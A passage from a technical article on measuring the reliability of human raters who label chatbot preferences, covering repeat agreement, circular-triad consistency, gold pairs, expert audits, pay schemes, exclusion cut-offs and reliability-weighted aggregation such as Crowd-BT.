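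The remedy is to repeat clear pairs. If the task asks how strong each preference is, the developer can repeat pairs on which the rater reported a strong preference. This is fair to people with minority tastes, since a pair can be clear to them even if most people would choose the other response. But a rater who works out the rule can easily evade the check by calling every preference slight, so it is better to also repeat some pairs chosen on other grounds.

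### How often people repeat their choices

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people like it when a chatbot uses what it remembers about them, and also measured the self-consistency of their preference labels. Participants judged pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, where one answer drew on personal memories and the other did not. They could call either answer much better or slightly better, or say the two were about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden.

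They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). They repeated their choice in 34 of the 46 cases where the original preference was strong (73.9%) and in 17 of the 29 where it was slight (58.6%). This is what one would expect if close calls cause much of the inconsistency, but a 15-point gap between such small groups could easily arise by chance. The researchers nevertheless trained and tested their reward model only on the 291 strong preferences.

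If we take the 68% at face value and assume no wavering, Liu and colleagues' formula gives an effort rate of 0.36, and even with independent lapses it gives only 0.6. People judging answers to their own questions seem unlikely to have guessed that often. Wavering and the researchers' counting method are likelier explanations for much of the shortfall. Someone who first preferred one answer and later called the two about the same did not count as repeating the choice. This could matter, because about 18% of the judgements the researchers kept were ties. The 68% is therefore not directly comparable with a repeat rate from a forced choice between two options.

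The researchers also removed 151 of the 972 original judgements (16%) before training, because a pair was incomplete, the participant had failed an attention check, or the participant's behaviour was otherwise abnormal. The 75 repeated judgements were a separate set used only to measure consistency, and failing a repeat was not a reason for removal.

Their reward model predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences correctly, which the researchers describe as approaching the 73.9% repeat agreement. However, a model's accuracy can exceed repeat agreement. If a person chooses one answer 70% of the time, they give the same answer twice only 58% of the time, but a model that always predicts their more common choice is right 70% of the time. With repeat agreement of 73.9% on a forced choice, the best possible accuracy would be between 74% and 85%, depending on how the indecision was spread over the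 pairs, so the model may have had more room to improve than the comparison suggests.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) included a repeat test in a study of how alike different chatbots sound. Eight people rated the similarity of pairs of responses on a five-point scale. They rated overall similarity in the first round, then meaning and form separately in a second round a day later. In each round, every person saw three pairs a second time, with the two responses swapped and at least 12 other items in between.

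Eight people did three repeats each, which gave 24 repeated ratings of each kind. People gave exactly the same rating 16 times for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and no rating moved by more than one point. These are similarity ratings, so they do not show how stable preferences are. The short gap may have made the ratings more consistent, since 12 items take only minutes.

Two people agreed much less about meaning than about form. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, was 0.33 for meaning and 0.61 for form. Yet individuals repeated their meaning ratings at least as often as their form ratings. This would be expected if the disagreement came from opinion rather than carelessness, with each person having a steady but personal idea of what it takes for two texts to mean the same thing. However, twenty-four ratings are too few to establish that explanation.

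Each person also received two catch items per round, in which both responses were identical. Of the 48 ratings, 46 were the maximum of five and the other two were four. These items must be adapted for preference labeling, because neither of two identical outputs is better. If the task allows ties, a careful rater should choose a tie. If it forces a choice, no single answer is wrong, but a rater who picks the left-hand copy nearly every time probably has a habit of choosing that side.

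People are also inconsistent when they label texts one at a time. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 crowd workers label 50 items in each of four tasks, then repeat the work two weeks later. The tasks were to spot offensive language, judge whether a text's sentiment was positive or negative, decide whether one sentence followed from another, and tell whether a word referred to something mentioned elsewhere. Workers gave the same answer both times in 74.2% of cases, ranging from an average of 69.2% for sentiment to 80.5% for the last task.

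| Work | What people judged | People | Gap | Same answer on repeat | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Which answer is better | 10 | 3 days | 68.0% | not applicable |
| Qiu and colleagues | Overall similarity, 1 to 5 | 8 | 12 or more items | 67% | not comparable |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Four labelling tasks | 16 | 2 weeks | 74.2% | 66.7% |
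| Abercrombie and colleagues | Hateful or not | 22 | 2 to 8 weeks | 74.5% | 64.2% |

In the four labelling tasks, two people disagreed on 33% of items, while the same person gave a different answer the second time on 26%. Differences between people therefore added only about 7 points to the inconsistency within each person. If this held for preference labels, much of the apparent disagreement between labellers would be indecision or inattention. But Abercrombie and colleagues chose items on which earlier labellers had disagreed, so ordinary items would probably produce more stable answers.

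The individual scores in that experiment ranged from 67.5% to 81.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. With 200 items per person, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points, so a developer who dropped the lowest scorer might well be removing someone who was just unlucky.

Scores in the hate-speech experiment ranged much more widely, from 20.0% to 91.6%, even though all 22 people had passed every attention check. The question had two options, so a person guessing at random would match about half the time. The 20% score is far below that, so it must have had a systematic cause, such as the person reversing the two options in one round or a fault in the data. A developer who finds a score like this should investigate before concluding that the rater is careless.

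Even a clearly competent rater can have low repeat agreement. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), a single expert read three Sumerian myths three times, at intervals of between five weeks and ten months. Each time, the expert divided the myths into episodes and gave every episode one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "return". The expert placed the boundaries fairly consistently, with Cohen's kappa between 0.47 and 0.73, but kappa for the functions was only 0.17 to 0.29. The expert had invented the scheme, so poor training cannot explain the inconsistency. One reader interpreting myths differs greatly from thousands of raters comparing chatbots, but the case shows how unstable a considered judgement can be when the categories are open to interpretation.

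Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use repeat agreement and inter-rater agreement together to explain why people disagree about an item. If individuals are consistent with themselves but differ from each other, the item should be subjective. If they are inconsistent with themselves and with each other, the item should be ambiguous or difficult, or the work poor. As a test, two specialists sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones. The specialists agreed poorly with each other, with kappa between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task, and their categories were not significantly related to the two measures. The idea is reasonable, but the researchers acknowledge that this experiment did not support it. Developers should be cautious about explaining disagreement on any particular pair this way.

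### Circular choices

Showing a pair twice uses up a label that adds little to what the developer knows about the outputs. Developers can test consistency without repeats by looking for circular choices. If a rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no ranking of the three outputs fits all the choices. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, proposed checking for such circles instead of repeating items, partly because repeats lengthen the session and tired raters let their standards slip.

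With only three outputs, the test is weak. Three forced choices can come out in eight ways, and only two of those are circular, so a rater who guesses will look consistent 75% of the time. Amidei concluded that the measure does not suit forced choices and recommended allowing ties, which lowers that rate to 48%. Another solution is to compare more outputs. Five outputs make ten pairs, and the ten choices can come out in 1,024 ways, of which only 120 fit a ranking, so a guesser would look consistent 12% of the time.

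Kendall and Babington Smith (1940), in *On the method of paired comparisons*, introduced the standard measure, called the coefficient of consistence and written ζ (zeta). It compares the number of circular triads, meaning sets of three outputs with circular choices, with the largest number possible. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, set out the calculation. The rater compares each of n outputs with every other. If output i wins sᵢ of its comparisons, the number of circular triads is

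T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2.

The first term is the number of ways to pick three outputs. In any three that are not circular, exactly one output beats the other two, and the second term counts those cases. The largest possible value, T_max, is (n³ − n)/24 when n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 when n is even. The coefficient is then

ζ = 1 − T/T_max,

which is 1 when there are no circles and 0 when there are as many as possible.

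Suppose a rater compares five answers to the same prompt. The choices fit the ranking A, B, C, D, E except that the rater once picks E over A.

| Answer | Beats | Wins s | s(s − 1)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | 3 | 3 |
| B | C, D, E | 3 | 3 |
| C | D, E | 2 | 1 |
| D | E | 1 | 0 |
| E | A | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 10 | 7 |

There are ten ways to pick three of the five outputs, so T = 10 − 7 = 3. The circles are A–B–E, A–C–E and A–D–E. The maximum number of circles for five outputs is (125 − 5)/24 = 5, so ζ = 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

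A single odd choice out of ten has produced a low score. If the rater had reversed D and E instead, the choices would have fitted another ranking and ζ would have stayed at 1. ζ therefore falls sharply when a rater reverses two outputs that are far apart in the ranking, but does not change when the rater reverses two neighbours. This is convenient for quality control, because neighbours are often close calls. But it also means that reversing one of the ten choices at random has a 40% chance of producing no circle.

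A rater who guesses on five outputs gets an average ζ of 0.5, because each set of three is circular a quarter of the time, which produces 2.5 circles on average. The rater in the example, who departed from a clear ranking only once, scored lower than that. The average for guessing is 0.3 with eight outputs and approaches zero only as the number of outputs grows. A developer should compare ζ with the average for guessing on the same number of outputs, and not rely on one small set.

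The coin-flip model lets us compare circles with repeats. Suppose the outputs have a clear order and each label has an independent chance ε of being reversed. A set of three produces a circle if only the choice between the best and the worst is reversed, or if only the other two choices are. This happens with probability ε(1 − ε). For a rater with η = 0.8, and so ε = 0.1, that is 9%, while the same rater would fail 18% of repeats. A set of three is half as likely as a repeat to reveal an inconsistency, but every label in it also provides new information about the outputs for training the reward model.

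Careful raters can also produce circles. *From Top-Right to User-Right* (Bobák, Čmolík and Čadík, 2024), a study of where people like town names to appear on maps, mentions lapses of attention and incompetence as causes, but also options that are too alike. Amidei adds a cause that is a particular danger for preference labels. A rater asked a vague question may judge each pair carefully but by a different standard, for example by choosing A over B because it is more accurate, B over C because it is clearer, and C over A because it is shorter. Amidei therefore considers the test less appropriate for broad criteria such as overall quality, which many preference tasks ask about.

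High inter-rater agreement does not rule out circular choices. *The Effects of Object Shape, Fidelity, Color, and Luminance on Depth Perception* (2020), a study of how people judge distance in augmented reality, points out that individuals can be inconsistent while the group agrees strongly, if everyone makes the same circular choices.

If the task allows ties, the usual maximum number of inconsistent sets of three items no longer applies. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) shows that, with four items, the maximum rises from two sets to all four. Because the coefficient is based on only three items at a time, it can also miss broader patterns. In simulations for *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026), a test based on circular triads had limited power to detect choices that no ranking could explain, and a method that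 pooled information from all the comparisons did substantially better.

Most preference datasets also contain no sets of three to check, which is a more basic obstacle. A typical dataset has one pair of outputs per prompt, and comparing answers to different prompts makes no sense. Even when a prompt has many outputs, a set can be checked only if the same rater judged all three pairs. Pokharel and colleagues estimate ζ from incomplete data by using only the complete sets, but these are rare in sparse data. If a rater sees a random tenth of the possible pairs, only one set in a thousand will be complete. The rankings that raters produced for InstructGPT do not help either, because a rater who places nine outputs in order, however carelessly, cannot create a circle.

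A developer who wants to use the test therefore has to generate several outputs for some prompts and show the pairs separately. Bobák and colleagues did this with crowd workers and students. Each person compared eight positions for the names on a map, judging all 28 pairs on each of three maps, with the left and right sides assigned at random. The researchers used each person's 84 comparisons to calculate an individual coefficient. Someone training a chatbot could use 84 comparisons to cover 84 different prompts instead, which would usually improve the reward model more. It makes more sense to collect complete sets for a few prompts and ordinary pairs for the rest.

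### Raters who are consistently wrong

Repeating a pair and checking for circular preferences test for different things, as two extreme cases from Pokharel and colleagues show. Someone who follows a new random ranking each session will never produce a circle but will often contradict the previous session. Someone who always gives the same circular answers will pass every repeat but fail the check for circles. The researchers found a milder version of this difference when they had three language models prioritize homeless households or emergency patients. Llama produced the fewest circles, while Qwen's rankings changed least from one run to the next.

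A rater who always picks the longer answer passes both tests. As long as the lengths differ, that rater will choose the same answer on every repeat, even when the sides are swapped, and will have a ζ of exactly 1. The same is true of an arena voter who ranks chatbots by company rather than by their answers. A careful reader who is torn over close calls will score lower than either. If the developer pays for consistency, raters have a reason to stop weighing the answers and adopt a simple rule.

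Workers could also hand the task to a chatbot. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to predict which answer each participant would prefer, showing it every pair in both orders. GPT-5.2 made the same choice both times on 77.7% of the 291 pairs with a strong preference, while people repeated their own strong preferences 73.9% of the time. Its consistent choices matched the participant's preference only 60.2% of the time.

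## Pairs with known answers and expert audits

A rater who always picks the longer answer can pass every test of self-consistency. To catch this, the developer has to compare the rater's choices with an outside standard. A *gold pair* is a pair with a known or nearly certain answer, which the developer mixes in with the ordinary work. An *instructed question* is a pair with an added sentence that tells the rater what to click, such as "select the first option". In an *audit*, an expert relabels a sample of a rater's completed work, and the developer counts how often the two agree.

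An instructed question shows only whether the rater read the instruction, and a rater who spots it can answer it without reading either output. A gold pair requires the rater to judge the outputs, but only on pairs that are easy to judge. An audit also covers hard pairs, but it compares the rater with another person whose tastes may differ.

### What makes a pair gold

On some pairs, almost everyone will choose the same output, whatever their tastes. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) used a pair in which someone bitter about a break-up asks how to make an ex feel bad on social media. One answer advises against it and suggests talking to friends or a therapist. The other recommends hurtful comments on the ex's photos. The researchers asked which answer was safer, and a careful person would almost certainly choose the first.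 They contrast these pairs with close calls, such as two similar short histories of the bed.

The wording of the task also matters. In the example about the ex, raters would probably agree less often if they were asked which answer is *better*, since some people dislike being lectured.

If every careful person chooses the expected answer, a rater with effort rate η passes a gold pair with probability (1 + η)/2. A rater who always guesses will pass ten such pairs in a row about once in 1,000 attempts. But if only 95% of careful people choose the expected answer on each pair, a fully careful rater has a 60% chance of passing all ten. If only 90% do, the chance falls to 35%. If the same people reject the expected answer each time, for instance because they dislike answers that moralise, the developer will remove them for holding that opinion.

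A majority verdict is not enough to make a pair gold. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often make up answers on the spot, especially to questions about values. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority's verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. Gold pairs built from the original verdicts would have tested raters against answers that depended on who happened to take part.

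A gold pair must also look like an ordinary one. If raters can tell the difference, they can save their effort for the gold pairs and guess on the rest, and their pass rate will not reflect the quality of the labels the developer wants to use. Gold pairs are hard to disguise because they need a near-certain answer, and an obvious winner can show raters that a pair is a test. Raters who skim may also get the obvious pairs right and guess on harder ones. Developers can make skimming less effective by choosing gold pairs in which the worse output starts well but contains a serious error later. If the better output is also the shorter one, raters who always choose the longer one will fail.

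### Choosing gold pairs with a reward model

Writing gold pairs by hand is slow, so Liu and colleagues select them from the unlabelled data with an existing reward model. From the model's scores, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability P that people prefer the first output. The certainty of the pair is

certainty = 2 × |P − 1/2|,

which is 0 when the two outputs have equal chances and 1 when one of them is sure to win. The developer ranks the pairs by certainty and takes those at the top. A pair with P = 0.69 has a certainty of only 0.38. For the two gold pairs in the researchers' own experiment, a reward model gave the better answer a probability above 0.9999, which requires a score gap of more than 9.

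To check the method, the researchers compared the predictions of Skywork, a publicly available reward model, with the existing labels in six preference datasets. On the 10% of pairs with the highest certainty, the predictions matched the labels more than 90% of the time in most of the datasets. Two smaller reward models produced a similar pattern.

Some of the datasets made this easier. In one, GPT-4, not people, had supplied the labels. In another, the researchers kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer and counted the safe one as correct. An accuracy of 90% would also be too low for a gold set, although the few dozen most certain pairs should be more accurate than the top tenth as a whole. Liu and colleagues suggest that human experts review the model's selection. They recommend a few tens of gold pairs, or up to a hundred, since raters can learn to recognise a small set and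 share the answers.

### Gold pairs against instructed questions

Liu and colleagues then compared gold pairs with instructed questions on Prolific, a crowd platform. Each of 90 raters chose the safer answer in nine pairs of answers to risky requests. Two of the pairs were tests. For 45 raters, these were ordinary gold pairs. The other 45 saw the same pairs with an added sentence identifying an attention check and specifying which answer to select. The researchers told everyone that a bonus worth half the base payment depended on the check. They measured accuracy on the other seven pairs, treating the dataset's existing labels as correct.

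| Test | Accuracy of raters who passed both | Accuracy of raters who failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold pairs | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed questions | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Raters who passed either kind of test scored higher than those who failed, and the gap was 4 points larger for gold pairs. The researchers conclude that gold pairs are more effective, but the experiment is too small to establish this. Each person had only seven scored pairs, so one answer changes a person's score by 14 points. The 4-point difference would have a standard error of about 5 points even if each group had split evenly between passing and failing.

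The instructed questions were also at a disadvantage because, in the published version, the instruction added to the break-up pair was to select the harmful answer, although the task was to choose the safer one. A rater who read both answers but missed that instruction, or who followed the original task instead, would have failed. Some of the scored pairs also had doubtful labels. In one, both answers explain how to shame a political opponent, so a careful rater could easily have disagreed with the label.

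### Whose answers the gold pairs contain

When a developer uses a reward model to choose the gold pairs, raters pass by giving the same answers as the model. This is harmless if each pair has only one reasonable answer. But if the model has learned a bias from earlier raters, the developer will favour new raters who share it and then train the next reward model on their labels. A rater who uses a chatbot to do the work will probably pass too.

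Using a second reward model to check the gold pairs may not help much. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models with the survey answers of 60 American demographic groups. Some models matched people's opinions better than others, but they tended to rank the groups in a similar order (average rank correlation 0.67). They came closest to the opinions of people from the American South with less formal education. Two models that agree on a gold pair may therefore share a bias. The source of such a bias is also hard to trace. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), a study of reward models' bias against African American Language, notes that developers publish little about who labelled most reward datasets.

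Elle's survey questions covered disputed subjects, which carefully chosen gold pairs might avoid, so the results do not show that such gold sets are biased in practice. A developer can guard against the risk by asking a varied group of people to label the candidate pairs and keeping only those on which everyone agrees. The group needs to be large. If 20 careful people all agree, the share of all careful people who would agree could still be as low as 86%, at the 95% confidence level. With 100 people, the figure is 97%. The expense is easier to justify because the same gold pairs can be used to check many raters. If raters who do well on other checks keep failing one gold pair, the pair is probably faulty.

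### What an audit can measure

An audit needs no special pairs, because the expert relabels ordinary ones. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues work out how agreement with the expert depends on the rater's effort. For a given pair, let p be the chance that a careful rater picks output A and pₑ the chance that the expert does. Then define

c = 4(p − 1/2)(pₑ − 1/2).

The value of c is 1 when both are certain to pick the same output, 0 when either is completely torn, and negative when they lean in opposite directions. A careful rater agrees with the expert with probability (1 + c)/2, and a careless one agrees half the time. Averaged over all pairs, this gives

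agreement with the expert = (1 + c̄η)/2,

where c̄ is the average of c and η is the effort rate. A perfect set of gold pairs has c̄ = 1.

Close pairs make c̄ small, which makes differences in effort harder to detect. Suppose that p and pₑ are both 0.84 on every pair, so that c̄ is 0.46. A fully careful rater agrees with the expert 73% of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of the pairs agrees 68% of the time. If every pair had an obvious winner, the figures would be 100% and 90%. To tell these two raters apart with at most a 5% risk of mistaking either one for the other, the developer would need to audit 29 obvious pairs or roughly 1,000 close ones.

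Liu and colleagues also calculated the smallest audit that could work on four real datasets. They assumed the easiest case, in which the auditor knows how opinion divides on every pair, and used reward models to estimate those divisions. Even so, three datasets (PKU, HelpSteer and Ultra) required 100 to 500 audited pairs per rater because many of their pairs were close. The fourth, Skywork, required far fewer because most of its pairs had a clear winner. For someone who labels 1,000 pairs a week, a weekly audit could mean relabelling several hundred. Liu and colleagues point out that a developer who can afford this could hire the experts to label the data instead, but would then need a way to check the experts.

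The formula also assumes that the developer knows c̄ and that each rater's tastes follow those of the population. Suppose a careful rater and the expert hold settled but different views on a fifth of the pairs. They will agree on 80%, and a developer who assumes c̄ = 1 will conclude that the rater guesses on 40% of the work. To reduce this risk, the expert could mark as errors only the choices that no careful person would make, instead of every choice that differs from their own.

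The formula for repeat agreement has the same form, with 1 − δ in place of c̄, where δ measures how much a careful rater wavers. A repeated pair is therefore more informative than an audited one when 1 − δ exceeds c̄ (0.46 in the example above). Audits still help find mistakes that a rater makes consistently, such as never checking facts.

### Blocking workers and rejecting batches

Pavlichenko and Ustalov (2021) used gold pairs in *IMDB-WIKI-SbS*, a dataset of 250,249 comparisons in which 4,091 crowd workers judged which of two photographed people was older. The researchers knew everyone's age, but people can look older or younger than they are, so the 200 gold pairs all had an age gap of more than 20 years. Each page contained three ordinary pairs and one gold pair in random order, and the researchers blocked workers who failed the gold ones.

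The average worker completed about 20 pages, enough to expose almost anyone who guesses throughout, but tests took up a quarter of all the work. The researchers did not measure how much the blocking improved the labels. The task also concerned age, which has a true answer, and a chatbot developer may struggle to find 200 pairs whose answers are as certain.

BeaverTails and Safe RLHF, two projects on making chatbots safer, audited their labels in batches. About 70 people at a labelling company judged answers to risky prompts. The company's reviewers checked each batch first. The researchers then inspected at least 10% of it and accepted the batch if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels. They considered 100% agreement unrealistic and worried that demanding it would add their own biases to the data.

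During the first two weeks of BeaverTails, the researchers rejected every batch. Agreement between raters rose from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months. The researchers credit much of the improvement to splitting the task in two. Raters had been judging safety and ranking the answers in one step, but after the change they checked each answer against 14 kinds of harm before ranking. A developer who had treated the early disagreement as carelessness might have dismissed people for following unclear instructions.

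In Safe RLHF, raters agreed on only 69% of comparisons for helpfulness and 67% for safety. This is hard to reconcile with the 90% requirement, because two raters who each match the researchers' choices on 90% of pairs must match each other on at least 80%. The researchers may have approved any label they found reasonable, without first choosing an answer themselves. The company's reviewers may also have corrected some labels before the researchers saw them. Either way, the 90% is not comparable with the agreement in Liu and colleagues' formula.

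A fixed 10% sample also detects poor labeling more reliably in large batches than in small ones. Suppose the researchers would agree with only 85% of the labels in a batch. If the batch has 100 labels, they check ten, and it passes 54% of the time. If it has 500 labels, they check 50, and it passes about a fifth of the time.

Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, criticise projects for choosing small audits without justifying the size. They recommend acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing. The developer chooses an acceptable error rate and an unacceptable one, then sets the risk of rejecting a good batch and of accepting a bad one. A program uses these figures to calculate how many labels to check and how many errors to allow. This can take half as many checks as estimating the error rate precisely. Some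 disagreement over preference labels is honest, so the developer should first audit people known to be careful to learn how much disagreement to allow.

### Paying raters for passing

A developer can also use these checks to set pay. In the Prolific experiment, raters earned the bonus only if they passed both tests. Every rater had the same offer, so the results do not show whether the bonus made people more careful. But Liu and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Harris in which rewards based on gold questions improved workers' accuracy.

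In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues compare two ways to pay raters. A pass-or-fail bonus goes to everyone who passes a set share of the checks, while proportional pay rises steadily with the share passed. In their model, the developer chooses the payment rule, and the rater then decides how hard to work. The rater dislikes both effort and uncertain pay, so the developer must pay extra to compensate for the luck in the checks. The researchers measure how much worse off the developer is than if it could observe effort directly.

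With n checks, this loss shrinks as 1/n under proportional pay, but only as 1/√(n log n) under a pass-or-fail bonus. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the loss to 25% of its original size under proportional pay and to about 44% under the bonus.

The bonus converges slowly because raters adjust their effort to the threshold. Suppose the bonus requires passing 90% of the gold pairs. A rater whose usual pass rate is 93% will earn it 84% of the time with 20 gold pairs and almost always with 1,000, so with 1,000 that rater can ease off to 92% and still be nearly certain of the bonus. A longer test reduces the safety margin raters need, so they settle closer to the threshold, where some still miss the bonus through bad luck. If raters kept their effort fixed, the chance of an undeserved failure would fall much faster as the test got longer.

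These results describe what happens as the number of checks grows, so they do not show which scheme is better with ten gold pairs. The difference also disappears if raters do not mind uncertain pay. A threshold gives the developer clearer control over how much effort raters put in. Under proportional pay, a rater who guesses on every gold pair still earns about half the maximum bonus.

If either kind of pay is tied to audits, a careful rater who agrees with the expert on 73% of close pairs can earn more by learning what the expert likes. The labels will then reflect the expert's taste instead of the rater's.

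## Deciding that a rater is unreliable

Repeated pairs, gold pairs and audits each give the developer a score for every rater, but the developer still has to decide what to do about low scores. Because luck affects every score, the developer may remove a careful rater (a false exclusion) or keep a careless one. A stricter cut-off keeps fewer careless raters but removes more careful ones. Only better evidence about each rater reduces both errors.

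### Flagging raters after ten repeats

Suppose careful raters make the same choice 95% of the time when they see a pair again, and careless raters do so 82% of the time. The developer shows everyone ten repeated pairs and flags anyone with eight or fewer matches. If the repeats are independent, a careful rater matches on all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 0.599, and on exactly nine with probability 10 × 0.95⁹ × 0.05, or 0.315. The rule therefore flags about 9% of careful raters. For careless raters the two probabilities are 0.137 and 0.302, so it flags about 56% of them.

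The rule looks less useful when careful raters far outnumber careless ones. If 100 of 1,000 raters are careless, the rule flags about 56 of them, along with about 78 careful raters. Most of the flagged raters are therefore careful, and the rule misses about 44 careless ones.

The chance that a rater is careless also depends on their exact score. In this group, it is 31% for a rater with exactly eight matches and 65% for one with exactly seven. If wrongly removing a careful rater does twice as much harm as keeping a careless one, the developer should remove only raters whose chance of being careless is above two thirds. A rater with seven matches is just below that threshold and would be kept.

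The table shows how the results change with the number of repeats and the cut-off.

| Repeats per rater | Flag at | Careless raters flagged (of 100) | Careful raters flagged (of 900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 or fewer matches | 55 | 167 |
| 10 | 8 or fewer | 56 | 78 |
| 10 | 7 or fewer | 26 | 10 |
| 50 | 44 or fewer | 91 | 34 |
| 50 | 43 or fewer | 82 | 11 |
| 50 | 40 or fewer | 41 | 0 |

With 50 repeats, a cut-off of 44 matches catches 91 of the careless raters and wrongly flags 34 careful ones. Keeping the old cut-off of 80%, or 40 matches, would let most careless raters pass, because they average 41 matches and a longer test brings scores closer to their averages.

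A cap on labels per rater limits the number of repeats. If a tenth of a rater's labels are repeats, the rater has to give 500 labels to produce 50 repeats. A cap of 100 labels allows ten repeats, and a cap of 40 allows four, which is too few to judge whether a rater is reliable.

The developer can use fewer repeats by testing in two stages. Every rater first gets ten repeats. The roughly 134 who match on eight or fewer then get 40 more, and the developer removes those who match on 35 or fewer of the 40. This removes about 49 careless raters and four careful ones. It takes about 15,300 repeats in total, compared with 50,000 if every rater does 50. The developer would have to exempt the extra repeats from the cap.

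Repeated testing increases the chance of flagging a careful rater. The cut-off of 43 out of 50 flags a careful rater 1.2% of the time, but one who takes a new test every week for a year has a 46% chance of being flagged at least once. Developers can avoid acting on a single slip by using a running score. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016), a study of how crowd workers' quality changes over time, accepted or rejected each task based on the worker's accuracy on the last 30 attention checks. A running score is checked many times, so a careful rater can still fall below the cut-off by chance, and it is safer to ask for a second test before removing anyone.

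### Answer times, favourite sides and fixed cut-offs

Many projects use simple rules instead of a calculation like this one. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *REASONER*, recruited about 3,000 people to watch short videos and say which features attracted them. The researchers removed a person and all of that person's answers if any of three things happened:

- the person's answer times were outliers on more than five questions;
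- more than a third of the person's answers to different questions were similar;
- more than a third of the person's answers to repeated questions were inconsistent.

With ten repeats, the last rule would remove anyone with four or more mismatches. It would remove 83% of people who guess every time, but only 9% of the careless raters in the example above and 0.1% of the careful ones. The rule is lenient when the pairs are clear, but if all ten repeats were close calls on which a careful rater picks one option 70% of the time and the other 30%, it would remove that rater two times out of three.

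The rule about answer times uses a fixed count, so people who answer more questions have more chances to break it. Each person in the project saw at least 18 videos and answered about five questions on each. If 5% of a careful person's answer times looked like outliers, that person would have a 29% chance of having more than five outliers in 90 answers.

The time a rater takes to choose is most useful when it is too short for anyone to have read the responses. Two chatbot responses of 300 words each take about two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so someone who chooses within ten seconds has not read both. Less extreme times are harder to interpret. A careful rater may stop reading when the first line of one response contains a serious mistake, and a slow rater may be reading in a second language or may have left the room.

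A preference for one side of the screen is easier to judge. If the developer assigns the sides at random, a careful rater should choose the left about half the time, whatever their tastes. The chance that a careful rater picks the same side every time is 1 in 512 for ten pairs and about 1 in 500,000 for 20.

Checking whether a rater always picks the same side is fair to people with unusual opinions only because the sides carry no meaning. *MisinfoEval* (2024) asked workers to judge the reliability of news articles, and removed those who gave the same answer throughout more than ten tasks. Such a worker may have clicked without reading, but may also have sincerely distrusted every article.

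Fixed cut-offs can remove a large share of submissions. In *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking* (2024), researchers rejected workers who failed at least four of ten attention checks and discarded 113 of 273 submissions. All the workers had approval rates above 97% and more than 5,000 approved tasks, so a good platform record did not guarantee that a worker would pass.

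### Estimating raters and scores together

Repeats and gold pairs use up labels that could have gone to new pairs. A developer can also estimate each rater's reliability from the ordinary labels, by checking how well that rater's labels fit with everyone else's.

Dawid and Skene introduced the basic method for estimating raters' error rates in 1979. They assumed that each item has a true label that nobody observes, and that each rater has their own table of error rates, which gives the chance that they report each possible label for each true label. The method starts with a guess about the true labels, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each rater's error rates. It then re-estimates the true labels, giving more weight to raters with low error rates, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle.

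*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies this to preference labels that can be A, B or a tie. It also reduces the training weight of pairs on which reliable raters disagree. An evenly split pair gets half of the maximum weight, so a unanimous pair can count at most twice as much as an evenly split one.

The reliability scores seem likely to penalise raters who happen to get many ambiguous pairs, although the researchers who proposed them expect otherwise. The method has no separate measure of how hard a pair is, so when raters split evenly on one, it treats each choice as about half right and lowers the score of everyone who judged it.

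The Bradley-Terry model supplies such a measure, because two outputs with similar scores make a close call. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, combined it with rater reliability in a method called Crowd-BT. Each rater k has a reliability rₖ, the chance of reporting the true preference. If P is the Bradley-Terry probability that A beats B, then

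P(rater k picks A) = rₖP + (1 − rₖ)(1 − P).

A rater with r = 1 follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, a rater with r = 0.5 guesses at random, and a rater with r = 0 reports the opposite of the true preference, perhaps after misreading the instructions. For r from 0.5 to 1, this is equivalent to the coin-flip model with r = (1 + η)/2, where η is the effort rate.

To fit the model, a computer looks for the scores and reliabilities that make the observed labels most probable. It maximises the sum, over all labels, of

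log[rₖP + (1 − rₖ)(1 − P)],

where P is now the probability of the output that the rater chose. The researchers add a small penalty on extreme scores. Without it, a group of outputs that never lost to the others could have its scores rise without limit. The fitting proceeds in four steps:

1. Set every rater's reliability to 1.
2. Hold the reliabilities fixed and find the best scores.
3. Hold the scores fixed and find the best reliability for each rater.
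4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose three raters, X, Y and Z, each compare answers from chatbots A and B ten times, and the model gives each chatbot a single score. X and Y pick A nine times each, and Z picks A five times. The first fit weights all 30 labels equally. A wins 23 of them, so if we ignore the small penalty, P is 0.77 and the score gap is 1.19.

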